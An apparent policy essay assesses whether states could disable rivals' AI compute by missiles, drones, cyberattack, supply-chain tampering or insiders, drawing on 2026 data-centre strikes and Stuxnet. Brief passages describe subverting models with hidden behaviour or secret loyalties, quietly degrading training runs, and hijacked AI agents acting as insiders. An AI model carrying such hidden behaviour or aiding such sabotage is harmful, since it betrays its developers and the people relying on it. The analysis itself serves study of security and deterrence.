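A state can use compute outside its territory. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* explains that current American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres outside China, with some restrictions. Epoch's smuggling estimates don't include this rented capacity. One of the largest sites outside the United States is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data centers* put it at 473 megawatts, nearly three times the power of Horinger.

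If the United States bombed a data center in a country such as Malaysia to deprive China of compute rented there, it would harm the host country and every other customer at the site. The United States could often cut off that compute instead by tightening its export rules or pressing the cloud company to close the accounts. China would find it harder to do the same to American compute abroad, because the chips and the companies that run them are mostly American.

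Much of the compute that American companies might use abroad is in countries friendly to the United States, which makes it harder for China to attack. The United Kingdom, third in planned capacity, has its own nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO, so a strike there could bring in the entire alliance. The Gulf states have no comparable defense guarantee, and Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates. Brookings warns that today's investments abroad could create dependencies that would be very hard to undo.

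War may also change where companies build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked ten countries by the returns on a hypothetical data centre and put the United Arab Emirates first, mainly because projects there are quick to finish. In their scenario of a prolonged war in the region, which delayed construction by a year and made insurance more expensive, the Emirates fell to sixth. If companies built in the United States instead, their data centres would be safer from regional wars, but more of their compute would be in one country.

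### How companies train one model at several sites

The argument that an attacker would have only a few targets is strongest if a frontier model needs one enormous site. That depends on how far apart chips can be and still work together.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes the hierarchy of chips in a data centre. A server usually has four to eight AI chips joined by very fast connections. A rack holds dozens of servers, and several racks make up a pod, the largest unit in which every chip can communicate with every other at nearly the same speed during training. Engineers often divide a model that is too big for one chip among the chips of a pod. These chips must be close together because they exchange results many times in each training step.

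Between pods or sites, engineers can divide the data instead of the model. The process then has four steps:

1. Each site receives a full copy of the weights and a different portion of the training data.
2. Each site runs its data through the model and calculates a correction for every weight.
3. The sites exchange their corrections and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average, so that all the copies match again, and the process starts over.

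The third step is the bottleneck. If a model has one trillion weights and each weight's correction takes two bytes, a site has to send two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. This takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one trillion bits per second. If the calculations in each step take ten seconds and the chips have to wait for the exchange, they are idle for 16 of every 26 seconds, or 62 per cent of the time. A link a hundred times faster would cut the wait to 0.16 seconds, but would require paying for much more fibre and equipment between the sites.

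The sites can also exchange corrections less often. If they do so once every 100 steps, the chips wait 16 seconds in every 1,016, less than 2 per cent of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging copies that have drifted too far can produce a worse model. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method of this kind called DiLoCo. In their tests on small models, eight groups of chips using DiLoCo communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and performed about as well.

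Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres, but did not publish how many chips each one contributed. On a much smaller scale, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights in 2024 on machines on three continents, using at most 112 H100s at a time. Companies rarely disclose how they divide a training run across sites, so the size of the largest multi-site run by late 2026 is not publicly known. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry and gives Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus as examples.

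### Is compute still a small set of targets?

Distributed training already makes it doubtful that an attacker could stop a frontier project by destroying one site. In the process above, each site has a full copy of the weights, so if a developer trains at ten equal sites and loses one, the other nine can carry on with 90 per cent of the compute and lose little or no progress. To stop the project, the attacker would have to destroy most of the sites or cut them off from one another.

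Training across multiple sites does much less to weaken the claim that a few dozen sites hold a large share of all compute. Google's examples link very large campuses, which satellites can see as easily as before. A developer that wanted to escape notice would need a great many small sites. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 18 sites the size of Horinger, or nearly 150 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. All of them would need fast links, and engineers would have to keep the run going when some sites failed. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a frontier training run across anything like that many small sites.

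The number of large sites is growing, though. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* counted 391 AI facilities worldwide in public plans for 2030. Even if the biggest campuses keep a large share, an attacker that needed to disable 80 or 90 per cent of a country's compute could face a much longer list of targets in 2030 than it does today. States that feared an attack might spread their compute out further.

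### Why inference is easier to spread

Inference needs far less coordination than training. When two people ask a model questions, the chips handling one question don't need to communicate with the chips handling the other, so a company can put complete copies of the model in many places and send each request to whichever has spare capacity.

Each copy of a model can also run on a few dozen chips. The two terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model would fill the memory of 25 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. With some room for working memory, the model could run on four servers of eight chips each. A site with 10,000 H100s could hold about 300 copies.

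An attack on the largest sites would still reduce how much inference the rival could do. Losing half its compute would immediately hurt a state that wanted to serve hundreds of millions of people or run huge numbers of AI systems as researchers. But if the state gave the surviving chips to its armed forces and intelligence services, they might notice little change.

The difference between training and inference is also shrinking. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model attempts many problems and developers adjust its weights according to how well it did. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so scattered sites can do it and send back the results, which are much smaller than a full set of corrections to the weights. As more of a model's training takes this form, a developer could move more of it to the smallest sites, which an attacker is least likely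 to have found.

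## What have attacks on data centres achieved so far?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026. Most of the sites ran ordinary cloud and internet services rather than frontier AI. These attacks are the best evidence so far of how much damage a few missiles or drones can do and how quickly owners and customers recover.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In early March Iran responded to an American and Israeli campaign by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March objects struck an Amazon Web Services data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. In its first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, Amazon reported that firefighters had shut off the building's power and its generators while they worked. Amazon expected restoring connectivity to take several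 hours, but in September it announced that it could not restore anything held only in that part of its network.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres, so that customers can carry on in one zone if another fails. The March strikes hit two sites in the Emirates directly, and a drone landed close to a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to a statement reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*. The strikes badly impaired two of the three Emirati zones. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Iranian missiles struck Amazon in Bahrain again in July, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent. The article also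 reports that the United States attacked a data centre in Iran.

On 15 September, Amazon gave updates on its customers' services, its own sites and the data stored there. Services had recovered best. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* explains that Amazon began advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first zone failed in March, and that most had moved before the second failed in April. The sites were in much worse condition. Amazon was still replacing equipment in the Emirates, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, when the region will have been down for about nine months.

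Amazon said it could not restore customer data "hosted exclusively" in its Bahrain region or in one of its Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Amazon did not say how much data this was.

Amazon also said that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its arrangement of zones could withstand. Separate zones protect well against accidents, because unrelated accidents rarely coincide. If two zones each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing by accident in a given month, the chance that both fail that month is one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker who hits one zone can choose to hit the other as well.

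### Russian strikes on Ukraine

Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion, as Microsoft reported that year in *Defending Ukraine*. Ukraine's government kept its systems running partly by moving data to cloud services elsewhere in Europe. In September 2026 Russia began systematically attacking commercial data centres in Kyiv. An attack on 23 September disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*.

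Four operators whose data centres were attacked fared very differently, according to accounts in Chris Stokel-Walker's *Scientific American* article on protecting data centres (2026), UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026), Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) and Mediasat's *Russia strikes Kyiv data center Cosmonova again* (2026).

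| Operator | The site | Services and data |
|---|---|---|
| MiroHost | Destroyed | About one customer in 20 affected |
| Parkovyi | Damaged beyond recovery | Client data running at backup sites in the EU |
| Datagroup | Damaged | All services continued from backup sites |
| Cosmonova | Damaged on 25 September, out of action the next day | Television broadcasts interrupted; data survived in remote copies |

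MiroHost lost its building, but most of its customers barely noticed because it had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia before the attack. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker that this had in effect doubled the company's capacity. Many Ukrainian providers cannot afford to do the same. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange, told The Kyiv Independent that operators without enough backup equipment would go down for a couple of hours at a time, but the internet as a whole would survive.

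The strikes continued on 2 December, when Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro. The Russian technology outlet CNews (2026) reported the attack but gave no details of the damage.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business. On 8 October drones set fire to its data centre at Sasovo, which stopped working. The next day they disabled several modules at Kaluga, and on 11 October they forced the Vladimir site to shut down. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* reports that one of Yandex's cloud zones became completely unavailable after the first strike. People across Russia had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes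 another Yandex data center offline* (2026) reports that after the third strike Yandex told cloud customers that its remaining resources were unstable and that they should use any other recovery plan they had.

Yandex recovered faster than Amazon did in the Gulf. According to the newspaper Kommersant (2026), the key cloud services were back on 23 October, 15 days after the first strike, and the platform returned to normal on 19 November, after six weeks. The Russian outlet ServerNews (2026) attributes part of this speed to reserve sites that Yandex had already prepared. Yandex also opened new availability zones in October and November. It did not repair the damaged sites in that time, so the figures measure how long it took to restore service without them.

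Yandex recovered 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data and blamed the loss of the rest on severe equipment damage and a lack of customer backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, and the company now turns backups on by default, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026). Yandex also restored access to 99.99 per cent of files on its file-storage service, the newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reports.

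The machines most relevant to AI were three supercomputers that Yandex used to train its models, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set Russian AI back because the computers run on American A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. According to CNews, Yandex later announced that all three had survived and that it was setting them up at new sites, but gave no date for their return. The company has an obvious reason to play down its losses. If its account is true, Ukraine put the buildings out of action without destroying the AI chips inside, and the training capacity was lost only for as long as the move took.

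These machines were also small by current standards. Their combined peak performance of about 70 petaflops implies fewer than 4,000 A100s, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has more than a thousand times as much compute.

Later in October Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Attacking an unfinished data centre delays computing capacity that the owner was counting on, but it doesn't interrupt any service or destroy customer data. Drones also struck a finance ministry facility at Gorodets that reportedly held tax databases. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* places the facility more than 600 miles from the front.

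The Russian government then had to look for spare capacity, which was scarce. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) cites estimates that customers were already using nearly 90 per cent of the country's cloud resources and that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data-centre capacity. President Putin ordered private operators to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity and hand it over within 24 hours if the government asks. Some companies looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, but they had fewer choices than Ukrainian firms because, as Mint notes, Russian law restricts where they may keep data.

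### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Iran said it had attacked Amazon in Bahrain because the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence, and Russia has claimed that many of the Ukrainian sites processed intelligence or carried military communications. Such claims are hard to check from outside, but a site's military role is central to whether it can lawfully be attacked. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts much the same test. A data centre that analyses satellite images for an army could meet both conditions even if most of its customers were civilians. The attacker would still have to take precautions,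 and to call off the strike if the expected civilian harm was excessive compared with the military gain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, therefore describes military work in a shared data centre as a liability for the site. A strike on a laboratory whose unfinished model has no military user would be harder to justify. The definition also covers an object's intended purpose, so an attacker could cite what the model was meant for, but a general fear of superintelligence would be a weak argument. In peacetime, the UN Charter also allows a state to use force on its own decision only in self-defence against an armed attack, and most lawyers reject extending this to a threat that may emerge years later.

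### What the cases leave open

None of these attacks hit a frontier training campus in a nuclear-armed country that leads in AI. Russia has nuclear weapons, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russian AI is three to five years behind that of the United States and China. The Gulf sites belonged to an American company, but they were in countries without nuclear weapons and mainly served cloud customers.

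The victims recovered by using computers that the attacker had not hit. MiroHost used computers in Poland, Amazon's customers used the company's other regions, and Yandex used its reserve sites. A disarming strike would aim to leave the rival with no computers to fall back on, so recovery times of two or six weeks don't show how long recovery from one would take. They are a better guide to recovery from a strike on a handful of sites.

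Frontier training would also be harder to move than a website. A hosting company can rent a few racks abroad, but the computers at Colossus 2 can draw about 25 times as much power as all the unused capacity reported in Moscow could supply. A developer that lost such a campus could continue the training run elsewhere only by taking chips from other work.

Size also helps protect the largest campuses. Yandex designed Kaluga for 63 megawatts, about a twentieth of Colossus 2's capacity, yet the drones disabled only some of its modules. An attack of the same size on an American campus might destroy one or two buildings but leave most of the chips running, unless it hit power or cooling equipment that the whole campus relied on.

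Repeating the strikes made them more effective. Cosmonova's data centre survived the first attack and failed after the second, and the cloud region in Bahrain went offline only when a second zone failed. But most customers in Bahrain moved out in the weeks between the two failures, so the slow pace of the attack helped them save their data.

### Could China and the United States reach each other's sites?

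The attackers of 2026 were close to their targets. Iran faces the Emirates and Bahrain across the Gulf, and Ukraine's drones flew hundreds of miles. Shanghai is more than 6,000 miles from San Francisco, and the five largest American AI sites are all much farther inland. The long-range drones that Iran and Ukraine used could cover only a fraction of that distance.

China has many conventional missiles that can reach Taiwan, Japan and the American base on Guam. The Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power put the range of a newer missile, the DF-27, at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. That would cover Hawaii and perhaps the north-western corner of the continental United States, but none of the five largest sites. The report also said China might be exploring conventional missiles of intercontinental range. If China built them, American officers who detected a launch could not be sure the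 warheads were conventional, and the president might have to consider a nuclear response before the missiles landed.

Chinese submarines or aircraft could carry shorter-range weapons closer, but enough of them to attack dozens of campuses would have to cross an ocean that American and allied forces watch. China could instead launch drones from inside the United States, much as Ukraine released drones from trucks deep inside Russia in June 2025 to attack bombers at their bases. Such an attack by China would be closer to covert sabotage than to a missile campaign, and it would be difficult to keep secret if it were large enough to hit dozens of campuses.

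American forces have better reach. In June 2025 bombers flew from Missouri, struck Iran's nuclear sites and returned without landing. The United States also keeps ships, submarines and aircraft with conventional cruise missiles in the western Pacific. But China's interior is much harder to attack than Iran. The Horinger campus is in Inner Mongolia, hundreds of kilometres from the sea, and American weapons would have to pass through some of the densest air defences in the world.

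China can reach little American compute with conventional weapons, however well it knows where the sites are. The United States could deliver far more weapons but would be less sure of its targets. For at least the next few years, China therefore looks unable to remove most American compute with a conventional strike. An American strike on the known Chinese sites looks feasible, though costly.

### Air defence

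Data-centre security has mostly meant keeping intruders out. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, told Stokel-Walker that operators could build screens around exposed generators and cooling units, hang nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance, and install radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect drones. Some newer drones transmit no control signals for the radio sensors to pick up. Aviation law usually forbids private companies to jam or shoot down drones, so operators can do little once a drone is on its way, and protection against a serious attack has to come from the state.

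Air defences reduce the number of drones that reach a target, but few stop them all. Suppose a battery intercepts each incoming drone with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If the attacker sends 20, two get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. This is poor protection for a small building that a single hit could disable, but much better for a large campus, because an attacker that needed 20 hits would have to launch about 200 drones. John Herrman, a journalist quoted in The Week (2026), says a drone able to cripple such infrastructure costs "less than a new car", so a well-supplied attacker might consider even 200 worth the price.

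Concentrating compute in a few places makes it easier to defend, although also easier to find. A state could station air defences at its five largest campuses, but it could hardly do so at the 150 small sites needed to match one of them. An owner therefore has to choose, at least in part, between defending a few campuses and spreading its compute across many sites in the hope that attackers overlook them.

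### Spare power and cooling

Power and cooling equipment is often the weakest part of a site, so spare transformers, pumps and generators can shorten an outage, especially if they are stored away from the equipment they would replace. On the first day in the Emirates, Amazon could not use its backup generators because the fire crew had turned them off. Spares also don't help if the chips have burned or been soaked, as happened to some of Amazon's equipment. Olshansky doubts that physical protection is practical in a war zone, and notes that no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb or missile.

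He prefers duplication, which Semafor's Rachyl Jones, as quoted in The Week, calls the cheapest way to protect data. Duplicating AI compute costs much more, because a second copy of a database needs only some storage, while a second Colossus 2 would need another 1.5 million H100-equivalents. No company would leave those chips idle in case of war. It would use them at once, and so have a larger AI programme spread over two sites, with no spare capacity at either.

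### Burial

Underground data centres already exist. The ServerNews article *Атака беспилотников на ближневосточные дата-центры AWS заставит пересмотреть подход к отказоустойчивости облаков* mentions some in the United States, Sweden, Germany and Russia, many of them in old bunkers or mines, and new ones in Israel. None is known to be close in size to the largest AI campuses.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed MAIM, claims that building a data centre underground takes three to five times as long as building on the surface. Horinger took about 20 months from land clearing to its first working building. Three times as long would be five years, and five times as long would be more than eight. If the power of the largest AI site kept doubling every ten months, a surface site that opened at the same time as the five-year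 bunker would be 16 times as powerful as one that had opened after 20 months. The trend may well slow, and an owner with a suitable mine could avoid some of the digging. But even doubling the construction time would be a heavy handicap for a state that believed it was in a close race.

Burying a data centre also protects its chips better than it protects its ability to keep running. A buried campus still needs electricity and cooling, so some equipment must remain at or near the surface. An attacker that destroyed this equipment could stop the computers for months, but the owner would keep the chips and could restart them after repairs or move them, as Yandex says it has done. To destroy the chips, the attacker would need much heavier weapons, such as the 13-tonne bombs that American aircraft dropped on Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow in 2025. Even then, it might not be able to tell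 whether the attack had worked.

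## Could cyberattack or covert sabotage do the work of missiles?

China could hit few American data centres with conventional missiles, but it could launch a cyberattack from any distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that missile strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary because a state could disable a rival's AI project more easily by hacking or covert sabotage. But that argument is about stopping one dangerous project. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to disable most of the rival's compute at about the same time and keep it disabled.

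### Power and cooling

A cyberattack could stop a site's chips by cutting off its electricity or cooling, or by disrupting the grid that supplies it. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, calls the American grid the "strategic chokepoint" in the AI race. He writes that Chinese operatives have already broken into it to plant the means of disrupting it during a conflict, and that only 10 to 20 per cent of the electricity system falls under federal cybersecurity oversight.

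The owner would notice at once that the chips had stopped, but might need longer to work out that an attack was the cause. The length of the outage would depend mostly on whether equipment broke. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by working switches by hand. If an attack wrecked large transformers, the outage could last months, because manufacturers often take more than a year to deliver new ones. Krejsa expects batteries, on-site generation and other modern equipment to make the grid better at containing such failures, but Chinese companies make many of the parts.

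### Quiet degradation of training

An attacker could also let training continue and make the resulting model worse. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, efficient or reliable, from subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour such as a secret loyalty. Sabotage is generally easier, but subversion could be worth more to the attacker. For example, a subverted military drone might work normally in tests but fail to engage any target carrying the enemy's markers. An army that relied on such drones might be worse off than one without drones.

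The effect lasts until the developer notices, which could take a long time. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so a developer might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. But developers also use smaller runs to forecast how quickly a large model should improve, and a big shortfall would make them look for a cause. The attacker therefore has to choose between doing a lot of damage and staying hidden. Slowing a 100-day run by 2 per cent might never attract attention, but it would gain the attacker only two days.

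A developer can repeat a sabotaged training run with less compute than the original took, because algorithms improve in the meantime. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer that discovered the sabotage eight months later could repeat the run with half the compute.

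### Tampering in the supply chain

An attacker can tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that chips, cables, cooling units and power systems could arrive with hidden weaknesses. It considers Chinese-made components especially risky, but does not assume that parts from elsewhere are safe.

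Sabotaging parts that many data centres share is the most plausible way to affect dozens of sites at once. The owner would probably know nothing until the parts failed. It would then have to find and replace every suspect component, which could take months, and it might not trust the supplier's replacements. But the attacker would have to prepare years in advance, without knowing which sites will matter most by then.

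China also worries about tampering in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible hidden controls in chips sold to Chinese customers, and Nvidia denied that there were any. That worry gives China another reason to make its own chips, which would leave American agencies with fewer chances to tamper.

A state could slow the growth of a rival's compute without touching any equipment. *AI Sovereignty* suggests that foreign information operations could inflame local opposition to data centres and to the electricity and water projects they need. The victim might mistake the campaign for an ordinary planning dispute. Such a campaign could delay new sites for years, but it would not affect chips already in use.

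### Insiders

An employee who already has access can bypass many of the defences that stop an outsider. *AI Integrity* notes that junior researchers and engineers can be as much of a risk as executives, since they attract less attention and work directly on training data and model weights. An intelligence service might bribe or threaten such a person, or get its own agent hired.

An insider could spoil a training run, help hackers get in or damage equipment. The company would probably notice serious damage, but might take much longer to find out who caused it. The effect could last for months if the insider went unnoticed, and once the company identified the insider, it would have to work out what else that person had touched. One insider might be enough to hold up one project. To disable a country's AI, the attacker would need people at several companies, all ready to act at about the same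 time, and each additional recruit would make discovery more likely.

### What Stuxnet achieved

The computer worm Stuxnet is the best-known case of physical sabotage by cyberattack. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it to slow Iran's uranium enrichment at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges separated out the type of uranium needed for reactors or bombs. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

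The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In a later report, quoted by the Iran Times, the institute judged that the Iranians probably did not know why the machines were breaking. They shut down many groups of centrifuges for months, which probably limited the damage. The institute concluded that Stuxnet delayed the Natanz programme in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but did not delay the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium.

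Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program differ widely. In 2012 The New York Times reported that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect* credits the worm with holding up enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach the nuclear deal. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". According to inspectors' records she cited, as quoted by the Daily Dot, the number of working centrifuges fell by more than 300 between May and August 2009, while the number being installed grew by almost twice as much.

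Those figures predate most of the reported replacements, so they can't settle the question. But the longest estimate came from officials whose government was behind the attack, and outsiders can't check it. The growth of the uranium stock is easier to verify and fits a delay of months better than one of two years.

Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz, to more than 60,000 computers, and security researchers found it in June 2010. Iran then set up a new cybersecurity unit and installed more centrifuges. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), Barzashka thought the worm had exposed weaknesses that might otherwise have stayed hidden. She also criticised its timing, writing in a passage quoted by Firstpost that a cyberattack could have bought valuable time if Iran had already been producing weapons-grade material, which it was not.

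Stuxnet destroyed about 11 per cent of the machines at one plant, after what must have been years of preparation. An equally successful attack on the chips at Colossus 2 would leave about 1.3 million H100-equivalents intact.

### Access that disappears after use

Hackers usually get in through flaws that the victim can repair. According to *Do we Need Cyber Warfare Treaties?*, which describes a study by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, Stuxnet depended on at least three such flaws, and Iran could have fixed any of them before the worm arrived. Axelrod's model uses an attack's "stakes", its "persistence" (the chance that it will still work later if it isn't used now) and its "stealth" (the chance that it will still work after being used once).

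In a simplified version of his reasoning, an attacker should strike now if:

gain from striking now > (*persistence* − *stealth*) × value of striking later

If persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.2, the attacker should strike now only if the gain is more than 60 per cent of what the same access would be worth in a later crisis. If the victim replaces its software so often that persistence falls to 0.3, the threshold drops to 10 per cent. AI developers change their systems constantly, so access saved for a crisis could easily stop working before then. This gives the attacker a reason to strike early, when the damage may matter least.

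### Confirming the damage

Satellites can photograph the damage from a missile strike, and may show that cooling fans have stopped after a cyberattack on a site's power. But a quietly degraded training run looks the same from outside as a healthy one. To know whether the sabotage was working, the attacker would have to monitor the run from inside the developer's network, and it might lose that access as soon as the developer became suspicious.

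A cyberattack is less likely to disable every target as the number of targets grows. If it has a 0.9 chance of working at each of the 36 largest known sites, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it works at all of them is 0.9³⁶, or about 2 per cent. On average, between three and four sites would keep running. An attacker with missiles could fire again at those sites, but a hacker might have no second way in. If all the sites shared a flaw, an attacker would have a better chance of disabling them together, but the defender could also defeat the whole attack by copying one repair to every site.

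### Resuming from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and other data that a developer needs to resume a training run. Developers save checkpoints regularly because parts of a large cluster often fail. Meta reported in 2024 that one of its runs, on 16,384 chips, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Even so, the cluster was doing useful training more than 90 per cent of the time.

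A sudden cyberattack would be one more interruption, though perhaps a long one. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses at most an hour of work, plus the time its computers are down. Quiet tampering sets the developer back further, because it has to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering began. If it discovers on day 60 that something went wrong on day 20, it loses 40 days of work. If it can't tell when the tampering started, it may have to start over. An attacker could also try to destroy the checkpoints, but it would have to find every copy.

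### The secrecy problem

A state can display a missile without making it less useful, but if it revealed that it had access to a rival's training systems, the rival would search for the intruders and repair the flaw they used. Access kept secret would not deter the rival, because the rival wouldn't know about it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, because they think deterrence depends on it. They also value cyberattacks that leave few obvious signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. These aims can conflict, because a developer that blamed a failed training run on its own engineers would not learn that its rival had punished it for racing ahead.

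A state could reveal its general skill while hiding its means of access. Stuxnet did this to some extent, since every government now knows such an attack is possible. But the rival would still have to guess whether the state could get into its systems this year, and a government that badly wanted superintelligence might bet that it could not. A state with many separate ways in could expose one as a demonstration and still have others to use, but outsiders can't tell whether any state has that many.

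Doubts about who carried out an attack further weaken the threat. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the American government usually identifies the source of a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove the case publicly. Deniability helps an attacker avoid blame, but it is less useful when the attacker wants its rival to know who attacked and why.

Cyber sabotage therefore looks better suited to delaying a particular project than to deterring one. The Cato Institute argues that if Stuxnet was meant to coerce Iran into bigger concessions, it seems to have failed, and that Iran had shown it was willing to make concessions on its nuclear programme long before the attack.

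### How well protected are AI developers?

The most widely used security scale comes from RAND (2024), which consulted 32 experts and identified 38 ways someone might steal model weights. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attackers a system could probably resist.

| Security level | Attacks the system can probably resist |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
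| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND designed these levels for theft and explicitly left out sabotage. Many defences would hinder both, since an intruder often has to enter the same network to copy weights or corrupt them. But a company could protect its weights from every known form of theft and still have its electricity supply sabotaged. A high level is therefore weaker evidence of safety from sabotage than from theft.

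*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, though some have adopted some SL4 measures. This would leave them exposed to the standard operations of major states. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 of these operations a year. The commentary also lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In the most serious, unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach its Mythos Preview model on the day the company began a limited release.

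Other assessments reach similar conclusions. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model while defending it against a capable state that made the attack a high priority. He thinks the United States would need years to reach that standard (SL5), and that building full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. IAPS found that AI data centres were not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states, and that no security standard existed specifically for them. Specialists have since begun to draft requirements for SL5, with 2028 or 2029 as the earliest target.

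Companies have reasons to delay improving their security. Nevo points out that they bear only part of the harm from a successful attack, and that those that spend heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that protecting research ideas at the two highest levels of security could require isolated offices, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These assessments mostly concern Western developers. Much less is public about the security of Chinese developers, so it would be rash to assume that they are easier for American hackers to attack.

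### Do the cyber skills of AI favour attack or defence?

AI models have become much better at hacking. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50 per cent of the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that by 2026 the British government estimated that capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The institute's tests also suggested that two 2026 models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, marked rapid progress in carrying out cyberattacks without human help.

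A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner. The owner has the added advantages that it can inspect all its code and, if it is a leading developer, use its newest model before anyone outside the company can. A laggard that attacked the leader would probably be using weaker models than the defender.

But the attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to find and repair many. Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI tools more slowly because they must test and approve changes to systems that people depend on. This delay matters more as attackers speed up. *Closing the AI Security Gap* claims that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. Flaws in power and cooling equipment will probably take the longest to repair, since engineers may have to shut the equipment down to change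 its software.

AI agents are also a new kind of insider. An agent that writes training code may have as much access as a human engineer, so an attacker that gained control of it would not need to recruit anyone.

For now, these skills probably favour the attacker in breaking in, especially when an advanced state attacks older electrical equipment. They help less in making the damage last. A model with a high benchmark score can solve set tasks, but staying hidden in dozens of defended networks until the right moment is much harder. Even if a model managed this, the attack would usually leave the chips intact, and the victim could use its own models to find the intrusion and rebuild its software.

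## Can model weights be destroyed once they have been copied?

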